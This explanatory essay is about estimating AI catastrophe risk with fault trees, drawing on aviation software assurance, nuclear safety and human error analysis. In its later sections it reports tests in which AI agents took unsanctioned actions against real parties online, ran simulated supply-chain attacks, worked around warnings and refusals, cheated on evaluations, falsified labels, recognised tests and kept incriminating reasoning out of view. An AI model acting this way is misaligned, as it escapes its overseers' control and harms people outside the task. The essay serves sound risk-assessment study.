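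The published ranking depends on how the inputs were grouped. The analysis varied all the starting threats together but split the barriers into small groups. If all 17 barrier entries vary together, the total ranges from about 7 to 22 per cent, which is wider than the range the threats produce. The ranking therefore doesn't show that the starting threats matter more than the barriers.

Compute controls were not one of the groups, although they appear in as many paths as alignment techniques. The same test on them gives roughly 11.4 to 14.4 per cent, slightly more than for alignment techniques. Each of these two barriers protects paths that make up nearly half of the total risk. Based on the preprint's numbers, a government choosing between them therefore has no clear reason to prefer alignment research, and the choice would probably depend on the cost of each.

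The ranking of malicious misuse is more doubtful because it depends on how many safeguards the authors thought of. Misuse has the lowest threat probability in the table but the second-highest path probability, since the tree has only two barriers against it and three against every other threat. A third barrier that failed half the time would cut the path probability from 2.5 to about 1.2 per cent and move misuse from second place to last.

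Jackson and colleagues argue that two models can disagree about the total risk and still be useful if they agree on which intervention works best. By that standard, the next step would be for another team to draw its own tree and check whether alignment techniques and compute controls still appear similarly effective.

### Does agreement with experts count as evidence?

The authors compare their 12.8 per cent with five earlier estimates and find it in line with them. The philosopher Toby Ord gave unaligned AI a 1 in 10 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century. Carlsmith's later estimate was above 10 per cent. The authors take 5 to 10 per cent from one survey of AI researchers and an average of about 14 per cent from an older one. The last estimate, from the consultancy Gladstone AI, is 10 to 80 per cent. Almost any answer between 5 and 80 per cent would therefore have agreed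 with at least one of these estimates.

The more basic problem is that experts' estimates of the final answer were used both to choose the inputs and to check the output. For power-seeking, the appendix states that the survey's median extinction risk of 5 per cent "implies" a threat probability of about 18 per cent. For alignment techniques, it cites Ord's 1 in 10, the survey's estimate of doom, and Carlsmith's 40 per cent for the premise that safe systems are much harder to build.

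The sources also often support the inputs only loosely. For 12 of the 23 inputs, the appendix notes that the source contains no direct quotation for some part of the estimate. The appendix also cites Carlsmith for "shutdown resistance" of about 65 per cent, but he gave that figure to two premises, neither of which is about switching an AI off.

The estimates are also not all for the same event. Ord's figure is for an existential catastrophe, whereas the preprint's top event is loss of control, which often does not lead to an existential catastrophe in its event tree. The tree gives about a 3 per cent chance of human marginalization, disempowerment or extinction, or about 7 per cent if a permanent lock-in of non-human values also counts as an existential catastrophe. Both figures are below Ord's 10 per cent. The comparison with Carlsmith is fairer, since he thought a permanent loss of human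 power would almost certainly be an existential catastrophe.

Jackson and colleagues hold that agreement between models should increase confidence when the models rest on different assumptions. The models here don't meet that condition, though it would be easier to meet if some of the inputs were measured. For example, the appendix assumes that monitoring misses about half of an AI's deceptions. Researchers could try to test that figure by having a model attempt to deceive its monitors and counting how often it succeeds.

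## How have engineers put software and human error into fault trees?

Engineers calculate a valve's failure rate by counting how often many similar valves stick, leak or wear out, then dividing by their total hours in service. A program, however, does not wear out. Butler and Finelli pointed out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that a fault in a program is there from the start. Every copy has the same fault, and fails whenever an input triggers it.

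A program is in that sense either correct or incorrect, but its failures can still be given a probability because nobody knows in advance which inputs will arrive. If each input has a probability *p* of triggering a fault, the chance of at least one failure in *n* inputs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A flight control computer that takes in data ten times a second handles 360,000 inputs on a ten-hour flight. To keep the chance of failure on that flight below one in a billion, *p* must be below about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵.

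### A level instead of a probability

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets stricter targets for worse failures. *AC 25.1309-1B*, its 2024 guidance on system safety, defines a catastrophic failure condition as one that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The probability of such a condition must be on the order of one in a billion per flight hour or less, and no single failure may cause it.

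Software generally gets a development assurance level in place of a probability. The industry standard DO-178C assigns the level according to the worst failure that the software could contribute to. Each level has a list of objectives, such as documenting the requirements, tracing them to the code and checking how much of the code the tests cover. Rushby, in *Explaining Certification*, sets the number of objectives beside the probability targets:

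| Worst effect | Target per flight hour | Software level | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | B | 69 |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | C | 62 |
| Minor | 10⁻³ | D | 26 |

A fifth level, E, covers software that has no effect on safety. In *AC 20-115D*, the FAA accepts DO-178C as a way to certify software and tells developers to satisfy every objective for their software's level.

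This arrangement exists because it was "not feasible to assess the number or kinds of software errors" that might remain after development and testing, according to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (1988), an earlier version of the system safety guidance. In a passage quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, DO-178C similarly says that it gives no guidance on mathematical models for predicting software reliability because they had not produced results "in which confidence can be placed".

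The one-in-a-billion target therefore excludes software faults, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. An aircraft fault tree can show where a software error would be dangerous, and so which level the software needs. But the probability calculated for the top event covers only causes other than software faults, so the true probability is higher by an unknown amount.

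It is also unclear how much safety each level adds. Moving from level C to level B adds seven objectives and stricter rules about independent checking, while the corresponding probability target becomes a hundred times stricter. In a separate talk, *Verification & Assurance*, Rushby grants that more checking might make software "more correct", but asks what that has to do with reliability.

### A billion hours without a failure

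Engineers could instead measure the software's failure rate by running it, but they would need a very long test to confirm a very low rate. If the software fails at a rate of one in a billion per hour, a billion-hour test still has a 37 per cent chance of finishing without a failure. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one in a billion per hour, testers need about three billion failure-free hours, or some 340,000 years on one computer.

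Butler and Finelli used a stricter requirement, a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. Software that just met it would run for about ten billion hours on average before its first failure. That is 1.1 million years of testing with one copy of the software, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running together.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar limit by asking what an observer should believe after a program passes a test without failing. If the observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and the program runs for *t* hours without failing, the chance that it runs for another *t* hours without failing is one half. A 50% chance of a billion hours without failure would therefore require a billion hours of testing without failure. For an observer to assign the same chance to a million hours after testing for only a thousand, they must have mostly believed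 the program was that reliable before the test began.

Fixing faults as they appear helps, but with diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated time between failures grew less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

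In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed bugs. Butler and Finelli extrapolated this trend and estimated that the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the flight requirement, and that the 23rd would take about 340,000 years to appear.

These limits are much less severe for a system that rarely has to act. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a program receives one input a month and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, testing it to the same standard would take 16 days. They did not think this would help with flight control, where inputs arrive constantly and testers also have to check whether each answer is right.

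### Software that might be perfect

Bev Littlewood later proposed estimating the probability that a program contains no fault that will ever make it fail. In *Software Verification and System Assurance*, Rushby (2009) presents this as a way to connect checking that software is correct with calculating the reliability of the system around it. Extra checking gives people more reason to think that the program has no such fault, even if it doesn't change the program.

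Littlewood and Strigini estimate that a failure rate of one in a billion per hour would give a fleet of 1,000 aircraft about a 10 per cent chance of at least one failure in 30 years. A program needs only a 90 per cent chance of being perfect to keep the chance of a failure over the fleet's life to at most 10 per cent as well.

Justifying the 90 per cent is harder. Littlewood and Strigini's paper gives a formula for an observer who starts with no opinion about a development method. After *n* successes in *n* projects, the expected chance that the next project succeeds is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Eight successes are enough for 90 per cent if the new project is like the old ones and all eight really succeeded. But nobody had a convincing measure of how similar two software projects are, and a program that has not failed yet may still contain faults.

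Conservative Bayesian methods combine a belief like this with test results. The assessor states only a partial belief, such as a 90 per cent chance of perfection, and the calculation uses the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with that belief. Ordinary Bayesian analysis requires a probability for every possible failure rate, which is more than most assessors can defend.

Suppose the program then runs for *t* hours without failing. In roughly the worst case, an imperfect program fails at a rate of 1/*t*, which is high enough to be dangerous but low enough to give it a 37 per cent chance of surviving the test. After the test, the chance that the program is imperfect is 0.1 × 0.37 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.37), or about 4 per cent, so the expected failure rate is about 0.04/*t*. Reducing this to one in a billion per hour takes about 40 million failure-free hours. That is a twenty-fifth of the billion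 hours that an observer with no prior opinion would need, but still far more than a manufacturer can test before the first flight.

The limits of the 1990s have therefore eased but not disappeared. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in all. He expects standards to omit quantification for that reason, and warns that a developer who merely follows a standard may then miss a chance to reduce the risk. The general industrial standard IEC 61508 does recommend statistical testing of software, although it includes the caveat that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

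### Four channels, one program

Engineers protect nuclear plants against broken equipment by duplicating it. Suppose a reactor's shutdown system has four channels, any two of which can stop the reactor. If each channel fails independently once in a thousand demands, the chance that at least three fail on the same demand is about four in a billion. Now suppose all four run the same program, and each demand has a one in 100,000 chance of triggering a fault in it. That fault is a cut set of order one, and the system fails about 2,500 times as often as it would from independent hardware failures alone.

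The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission deals with this by assuming the failure happens. Since 1993 it has required applicants to consider each accident in the plant's safety analysis as if a shared fault had disabled the digital protection system. If a safety function would be lost, the plant needs another way to perform it that is unlikely to have the same fault. In 2023 the commission also began to accept risk estimates as part of the case for other solutions. Britain's Sizewell B reactor backs up its computerized protection system with one that uses magnetic logic instead of software.

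The backup could also be a second program by a different team, but two teams often make mistakes in the same places. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson with 27 separately written versions of one program. On average, a version failed on 7 in 10,000 inputs, but multiple versions failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

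Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are hard for everyone. For example, suppose 1 per cent of inputs are hard, and each of two programs gets a tenth of those wrong and all others right. Each program fails on one input in 1,000, so independence would imply that both fail on one in a million. In fact, both fail on one in 10,000.

A long test may fail to reveal such a link. In Butler and Finelli's example, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in ten million hours. A hundred years of testing would probably show no joint failure, so testers might conclude that the versions fail independently and estimate that the system is several hundred times safer than it is.

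### A failure rate for people

The FAA treats human error much as it treats software. It does not consider it feasible to estimate how likely pilots or maintenance workers are to make a mistake. If specialists agree that the crew will recognize a warning and can respond without excessive workload, the analyst may assume that the crew will respond correctly. Otherwise, the manufacturer has to change the task or the aircraft.

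Nuclear analysts estimate the probability of human error because many accident sequences depend on what the operators do. Their field, human reliability analysis, grew largely out of the technique for human error-rate prediction (THERP), which Alan Swain and H. E. Guttmann developed at Sandia Laboratories for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In THERP, the analyst divides a task into steps and lists the possible errors at each one, such as skipping it or turning the wrong switch. The analyst then looks up each error's nominal probability, meaning its probability under ordinary conditions, in tables based on plant data and expert judgement.

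The analyst then adjusts this probability for the actual conditions, such as stress, training and the layout of the controls. For instance, a heavy workload doubles the nominal probability for a skilled operator following a step-by-step procedure and quadruples it for a novice.

A further adjustment covers dependence between tasks. A colleague who checks someone's work may trust that person, or may have misunderstood the same instruction. THERP has five levels of dependence, each with a formula for the chance that the second person fails once the first has failed. *N* is the second person's nominal error probability, here 0.003 for both people:

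| Dependence | Chance that the second person fails too | With *N* = 0.003 | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *N* | 0.003 | 0.000009 |
| Low | (1 + 19*N*)/20 | 0.053 | 0.00016 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*N*)/7 | 0.15 | 0.00044 |
| High | (1 + *N*)/2 | 0.50 | 0.0015 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.003 |

Even at low dependence, the second person misses at least one error in 20, however careful that person usually is.

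One THERP analysis estimated how often workers would make an uncorrected mistake when connecting emergency ventilation to tanks at a nuclear site after an earthquake. The chance that the first worker would connect it wrongly was 0.003. A second worker and a tank operator would each miss the mistake half the time, and checking a flow indicator would fail to reveal it 15 per cent of the time. Multiplying these gives about one uncorrected mistake in 9,000 attempts. If the analyst had treated the second worker and the operator as independent, with an error probability of 0.003 each, the result would have been about 28,000 times lower.

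In 1997 Barry Kirwan and colleagues published a test of THERP and two similar techniques on 30 errors whose true frequencies they knew. Thirty practitioners made estimates, ten with each technique. Overall, 72 per cent of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the truth and 38 per cent within a factor of three, and the inaccurate ones tended to be too pessimistic. Estimates this accurate can separate a very error-prone task from a safe one, but they are too rough for choosing between two similar procedures.

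Analysts using THERP have also produced widely different estimates for the same task. They may divide the task into different steps or read the tables differently, and the method gives little guidance on how much to adjust for the conditions. An analyst who publishes one THERP figure without a second team's estimate leaves out much of the uncertainty.

### What could carry over to AI models

AI developers could adopt the aviation approach without measuring any probability. They would use a fault tree to identify the behaviours that could contribute to a catastrophe, and would have to meet more objectives for the more dangerous ones. But DO-178C expects developers to trace requirements to code, and no engineer can point to the part of a language model that implements "do not help with biological weapons". Developers would need other objectives, such as a minimum amount of testing by outsiders,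 and would have to answer Rushby's question about how such objectives relate to reliability.

Possible perfection is of little use for the AI model itself, because users keep finding requests that get past its refusals. It may suit a small conventional program around the model, such as one that blocks network connections. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that formal verification is practical only if engineers design the system for it, which is a good reason to keep that program simple.

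Following THERP, an analyst could start with a nominal rate for a model's mistakes and adjust it for conditions such as a very long conversation. THERP also has formulas for dependence between failures. In the earlier invented example, refusal, filter and monitoring fail with probabilities of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.2. The chance that all three fail rises from 0.001 at zero dependence to about 0.006 at moderate dependence. There is no evidence that formulas for plant workers fit AI safeguards, but an analyst who uses them must at least state a level of dependence, which others can challenge.

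Some events have neither a usable rate nor an accepted list of objectives. For these, the analyst can enter a judged probability and record who supplied it and their reasons. The analyst can instead follow the nuclear regulator by assuming that the model misbehaves and checking whether the rest of the system still prevents the catastrophe.

The 1993 arguments concern failure rates around one in a billion, so they do not rule out measuring how often a model fails. About 3,000 trials without a failure would be enough to claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that a safeguard fails less than once in 1,000 attempts. But Littlewood and Strigini require test inputs to be statistically representative of real use, which is difficult when some users are searching for inputs that make the model fail.

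## Can a model's behaviour be given a failure probability?

In a fault tree for loss of control, the basic event "the model acts outside its authorisation" is too vague to be given a probability. The probability depends on which model it is, which tools and safeguards it has, what it has been asked to do, and whether the analyst counts per prompt, per task, per user or per year. The event's description needs to include all of these, for the same reason that "motor fails to start when power is applied" is better than "motor failure". Jackson and colleagues also want analysts to assess the whole system, including the tools and software around the model, rather than the model alone.

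The same failure rate can look tiny or nearly certain depending on whether it is given per step, per task or per year. Suppose an AI office assistant oversteps in one task out of 1,000, each task takes 50 steps, and an employee gives it 20 tasks a day for 250 days. The probability that it oversteps at least once is then about 1 in 50,000 per step, 1 in 1,000 per task, and over 99 per cent per employee per year.

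### What a clean test rules out

If a model fails each task with probability *p*, its probability of completing *n* independent tasks without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers who see no failures can set this equal to 0.05 and solve for *p*, which gives roughly 3/*n*. After 1,000 trials without a failure, they can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3 per cent.

For a company whose model handles a million tasks a day, a failure rate of 0.3 per cent would mean 3,000 failures a day. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take about three million trials without a failure. That is far fewer than would be needed for the one-in-a-billion targets that software testers could not verify in 1993, but some AI tasks take hours, so even a few thousand trials can be expensive.

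Even with a failure rate of one in a thousand, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 independent attempts is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

These calculations assume independence, an assumption that is easily violated. An average of one failure in 1,000 could mean that every task carries the same small risk, or that one task in 1,000 always fails and the others never do. If someone picks a task at random and repeats it 1,000 times, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 63 per cent in the first case and 0.1 per cent in the second. Running ten tasks a hundred times each therefore gives much weaker evidence than running 1,000 different tasks.

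The largest recent test of this kind appears in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in September. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and had a monitor grade Astra's behaviour from 0 to 4, where 4 means misbehaviour that forms part of a broader plan. No task received a 4, which puts an upper bound of about 1 in 18,000 on the rate. At a million similar tasks a day, up to 55 could still deserve that grade, even if the monitor never missed one.

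### One model, many failure rates

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has published some of the most relevant measurements. Its *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 test in which AI agents, models that use tools to work through a task by themselves, tried to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. The agents also had access to the real internet. In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action online against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions and found no resulting real-world harm.

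The overall rate of 8 per cent doesn't describe any of the seven models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs (21 per cent), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35 (3 per cent). The other five models took none in 44 runs between them, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 7 per cent.

With only 43 runs, the 95 per cent interval for Mythos 5 would be roughly 10 to 36 per cent if the runs were independent. But they were not, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to a single sustained effort by one agent, so the runs contain less information than 43 independent runs would.

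AISI then built a simulation of similar situations, in which other language models simulated the internet and the tested model could not reach any real system. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Astra completed a simulated supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on, in 29.2 per cent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent of runs and the older GPT-5.5 in none. AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking.

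OpenAI had earlier reported a rate of 12 per cent (60 of 499 samples) from the same AISI evaluation when the instructions didn't mention whether the internet was off limits. The two figures may differ because of the prompts or the scoring. When AISI made the limits more explicit, the count fell to 2 of 500. The clearer instructions therefore reduced the rate about thirtyfold, whereas the rates for Astra and Sol differed less than fivefold.

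OpenAI's own tests add several more rates for the same two models. Every row below except the fourth comes from the system card:

| What the model does, and where | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Works around a warning or access restriction in an office task | 64% | 19% |
| Attacks a planted, out-of-scope service during a very hard hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Causes an unintended outcome in office software, with a policy on when to ask the user first | 8.0% | 3.0% |
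| Completes a supply-chain attack in AISI's simulation | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| Tries to get around an automatic reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Does something in a replayed coding task that a user would strongly object to | 0.135% | 0.063% |

These events differ in seriousness, but any of them could count as the model acting outside its authorisation. For Sol alone, the highest rate is more than 400 times the lowest. The ranking of the models also changes between tests, with Astra doing better in all five of OpenAI's and much worse in AISI's.

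The second and fourth rows are the hardest to reconcile. In both, a model is stuck on a hard hacking problem, with the filters off, and could make progress by attacking something it shouldn't. Astra never did so in one test but did so in more than a quarter of runs in the other. An analyst who had only the first of these results would have entered a low probability in the fault tree, but OpenAI warns that this result covers only two planted services and doesn't show that Astra would respect every boundary.

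### From a hard test to an ordinary day

Neither AISI figure is a rate of misbehaviour in deployment, because most people don't give a model an extremely hard hacking challenge, open internet access and no filters. Some details of the July test made misbehaviour even more likely. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. OpenAI also points out that nobody had told the agents how they were allowed to use the internet.

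AISI's figures are better treated as conditional probabilities, so an analyst would also need to know how often the conditions arise. Suppose, for illustration, that one task in 100,000 resembles the September simulation. At an attack rate of 29.2 per cent, these tasks would produce about three attacks per million tasks overall, and any attacks during other tasks would add to that total. A company could use its records to estimate the share of such tasks, at least among its own customers.

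The multiplication assumes that a model behaves the same way in real use as in the simulation. In AISI's September test, Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. In real use, a person might have refused or not replied.

OpenAI tried to make the test itself representative by replaying staff tasks. It kept each conversation unchanged up to the last turn, then had Astra produce that turn again while another language model imitated the tools' responses. A language model used as a judge had to pick the real version from a pair, and it chose the imitation 42.6 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected if the imitations were perfect.

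The replay comes close to meeting Littlewood and Strigini's requirement that test inputs be statistically representative of real use. But it represents use by OpenAI's employees, who presumably don't often try to trick the model into building weapons, and the company treats the results mainly as evidence about internal use. Because the replay keeps the earlier conversation fixed, it also leaves out anything Astra might have done wrong several turns earlier. Where a model starts can affect what it does. AISI found no unprompted sabotage of safety research in the models it examined, but when it started them partway through an act of sabotage, it considered the results worrying enough to need close attention.

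A measured failure rate can also be too low because some failures go undetected. For *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, AISI used an automated monitor to search the records of hacking tests for out-of-scope or forbidden shortcuts. Every model tried them at least some of the time. GPT-5.4 did so in 67 of 475 runs, or 14 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI calls its rates lower bounds because the monitor misses some cases. If it missed a third of the runs in which GPT-5.4 cheated, the model's true rate would be 21 per cent.

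For rare behaviour, false alarms can be a bigger problem than missed cases. In the replayed coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags at the second-highest grade. A monitor that wrongly flagged one harmless task in 2,000 would have produced about 27 false flags. OpenAI's published examples, such as Astra using a password without clear permission, suggest that at least some flags were correct. Someone still has to check each one before treating the flag rate of 0.063 per cent as a failure rate.

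### Models that recognise a test

A pump behaves the same way whether or not an engineer is testing it, but language models increasingly generate remarks that they may be in a test. Researchers call this evaluation awareness and usually measure it by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it generates before it acts.

In OpenAI's replayed tasks, Astra showed evaluation awareness in 9.6 per cent of cases, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol and 0.76 per cent in the original conversations. In tests by Apollo Research, an organisation that looks for deception in AI models, Astra mentioned being evaluated in about half of the samples at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo also had Astra label data in a simulated research task, and Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. Because evaluation awareness was so high and testing lasted only three days, Apollo did not consider low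 rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about the model either way.

One way to deal with this is to remove the cases in which a model mentions a test. When OpenAI did so, Astra still received 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol, compared with 53 per cent fewer in the full set. This makes the comparison between the models more credible, but does less to support the absolute rate. An analyst who assumes nothing about the 9.6 per cent has to allow that Astra might have misbehaved in all of those cases if it had thought they were real, which raises the upper limit from 0.063 per cent to almost 10 per cent.

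Even that limit covers only the awareness that a model writes down. OpenAI reports that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. A chain of thought that shows no awareness is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be that the model has none.

A model's awareness that it is being tested can also make the results look too alarming. Astra often considered whether AISI's environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in it. If it attacked only because it had worked out that nothing was real, the 29.2 per cent would overstate the danger. However, AISI notes that in earlier security incidents, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going out of scope. A model willing to attack whatever it believes is fake is dangerous if its beliefs are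 unreliable. AISI was still running experiments to find out how much Astra's suspicion affected its behaviour.

### Abilities that a test fails to bring out

Some basic events are about what a model can do, such as "the model can break into a well-defended network without human help". A failed attempt may only mean that the testers gave the model poor tools, too little computing time or an unhelpful prompt. Getting a model to show its full ability is called elicitation, and testers can never be sure they have finished it.

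AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would defeat it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI regards these results as a minimum and expects that better software around the model, a bigger budget or a human guide could improve them.

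Sol's failures are therefore evidence about Sol with one set of tools and one budget. AISI has also found that raising compute limits changes agents' measured ability and how fast the best models appear to improve. A fault tree that includes "cannot break into a hardened network" as a safeguard should state the limits under which the model failed to break in.

A test can exaggerate ability too. Zero Energy had automated defences but nobody responding to the attack, and a mistake in its router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The result doesn't give the probability that Astra would break into a particular bank.

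### A new model every few months

Nuclear analysts could improve their estimates of failure rates as reactors accumulated years of operation, but AI companies replace a model before it has much of a record. GPT-5.5, for example, carried out no attacks in AISI's September simulations. An analyst who assumed the same of OpenAI's other models would have been badly wrong about Sol and Astra, and by December GPT-6.2 Astra was also in testing.

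AISI found no clear relationship between a model's ability and how often it takes forbidden shortcuts, and thinks that a company's training methods have a large effect. Analysts therefore can't simply extend a trend from older models to the next one. Changes to the surrounding system also make old data obsolete. In OpenAI's simulated office software, giving Sol a policy on when to ask the user before acting reduced its rate of unintended outcomes from 18.8 to 8.0 per cent, without any change to the model.

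Fresh data can be expensive. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15 hours and cost $168. A thousand runs of that length would cost about $168,000 and, if none failed, would bound the failure rate at 0.3 per cent. Bounding it at one in a million would cost about $500 million, and the model would probably be out of date before the tests finished. Counting failures therefore can't establish very low rates for long tasks, and researchers have looked for ways to learn more from a small test.

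### Forecasting rare answers from a small test

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use near misses to forecast rare failures. A model's answer to the same query varies, so a query that produces 99 refusals may produce a dangerous answer the hundredth time. They define a query's elicitation probability as the share of answers to it that show the unwanted behaviour. A test with no failures can still contain queries whose elicitation probabilities are well above zero, and these near misses serve much the same purpose as the precursors that nuclear analysts study.

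The forecast depends on how fast the largest elicitation probabilities grow as the number of queries rises. Jones and colleagues convert each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), and take the ten highest scores in the test. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used for events such as record floods, suggests that the highest scores should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit that line to the ten scores and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

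Suppose, using invented figures, that the most dangerous query in a typical hundred has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the most dangerous in a typical thousand has 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. On a straight line, it falls by another third with each further factor of ten, to 2.67 at 10,000 queries and 1.78 at 100,000. The most dangerous query in 100,000 should then produce the behaviour about 1.7 per cent of the time.

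For a fault tree, the more useful figure is often the chance of at least one failure when users send each query once. Jones and colleagues call this the aggregate risk and calculate it as one minus the product of (1 − *p*) over all queries. In the example it is roughly 10 per cent, several times the risk from the worst query alone, because thousands of less dangerous queries add to it.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues chose 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances and had a language model write large numbers of requests for instructions. They made forecasts from 100, 500 or 1,000 of these queries and compared the forecasts with the results from separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The models tested were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both from before their safety training.

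The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. Among misuse forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, the share rose to 86 per cent. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, did worse, giving too low a figure 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the straight-line method. Underestimates are the more dangerous error here.

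A factor of ten is about as accurate as nuclear analysts get from tables of human error rates. But the average error here was a factor of about 50 (1.7 powers of ten), so some errors must have been very large. The line is fitted to only ten points, and a different set of test queries can change its slope.

In most of the experiments, Jones and colleagues also calculated the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful text, or a key word in it. This takes much less computation than sampling thousands of answers, but it misses answers that give the same help in other words. They extended the method to the probability of any useful answer, which is closer to what an analyst wants to know.

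The assumption that will most often fail is that the test queries and the real ones come from the same distribution. Extending the line can show what a larger number of similar requests would do, but not the effect of a new trick published next month. The attackers in the misuse tests also did not adapt to the model's answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) similarly calculates the chance that at least one of *n* unseen queries is riskier than a chosen threshold, and it too draws those queries from the distribution that the testers sampled.

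### From benchmark scores to probabilities

Many events in a misuse tree depend on people as well as models, for example "the attacker gets into the company's network with the model's help". Testers can't run experiments on real criminals to measure how often this would happen. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, instead try to estimate the probability from a benchmark, a standard set of tasks on which developers score their models.

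Experts first estimate the chance that attackers succeed at a given step with little or no help from AI. They then estimate how that chance would change if the attackers had a model with a particular benchmark score. In an invented example, they put the chance of success at 10 per cent without AI, 15 per cent with a model that solves half the benchmark, and 30 per cent with one that solves all of it. When a new model solves three quarters, the analyst can interpolate a chance of about 22 per cent without consulting the experts again.

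Murray and colleagues collect the estimates using the IDEA protocol, in which experts make their own estimates, discuss them as a group, and revise them before the results are combined. For each parameter, the experts give a most likely value and a confidence interval. Murray and colleagues fit distributions to these answers and use Monte Carlo sampling to carry the uncertainty through to the final estimate. They have tried this method mainly on cyberattacks.

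The probability is still a judgement, but now about a narrow question, and later evidence can count against it. Murray and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a tenfold increase in damage. If the yearly figures show no such increase, the analysts need to review their estimates. There is still little data on harm clearly attributable to AI, so most of the mapping remains unchecked.

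Benchmarks also stop being informative once models solve every task in them. GPT-6.2 Astra already succeeds on every run of Zero Energy, so a stronger successor would get the same score and probability. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that a benchmark is an imperfect measure of ability and may reflect several abilities at once. It may also leave out things an attack requires, such as patience or money.

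A more basic limit is that a benchmark score measures ability, while "the model acts outside its authorisation" depends partly on inclination. AISI found that cheating doesn't clearly rise or fall with ability, which suggests that experts would have little basis for predicting unauthorised actions from benchmark scores. The mapping is therefore much better suited to misuse, where a person supplies the intention, than to loss of control.

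Few people know enough about both AI and, say, biological weapons to serve as experts, so Murray and colleagues also explore using language models as simulated experts, after comparing the models' estimates with those of human experts. Simulated experts are cheap, and an analyst could consult them again for every new model, which would help because the data goes out of date in months.

However, ten simulated experts provide less information than ten people. If they are copies of one model with different instructions, or different models with similar training data, they will tend to make the same mistakes. When every pair of estimates has a correlation *r*, the average of *n* estimates is only as precise as the average of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. Ten simulated experts with a correlation of 0.8 are therefore equivalent to about 1.2 independent experts. If such a panel gave similar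 answers, that would mostly show that its members are alike. Human experts who have read the same reports have a milder version of this problem.

Agreement with human experts is also a limited test, because a language model can reproduce expert opinion that is wrong. Simulated experts would be easier to trust if they had first done well on questions with known answers, as the THERP analysts had to in the 1997 trial. An analyst should avoid using a model to estimate its own risks, since the same flaw could affect both its behaviour and its estimate.

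### Which events can be measured?

A company can measure how often a version of its model refuses a fixed set of requests, or how many known attacks its filter catches. It can also measure the rate of fairly common misbehaviour, such as working around a warning, if it tests on tasks like those its customers set and checks a sample of the monitor's decisions. The company should record the date, model version and safeguards in use with each figure, and stop using the figure when the model or safeguards change.

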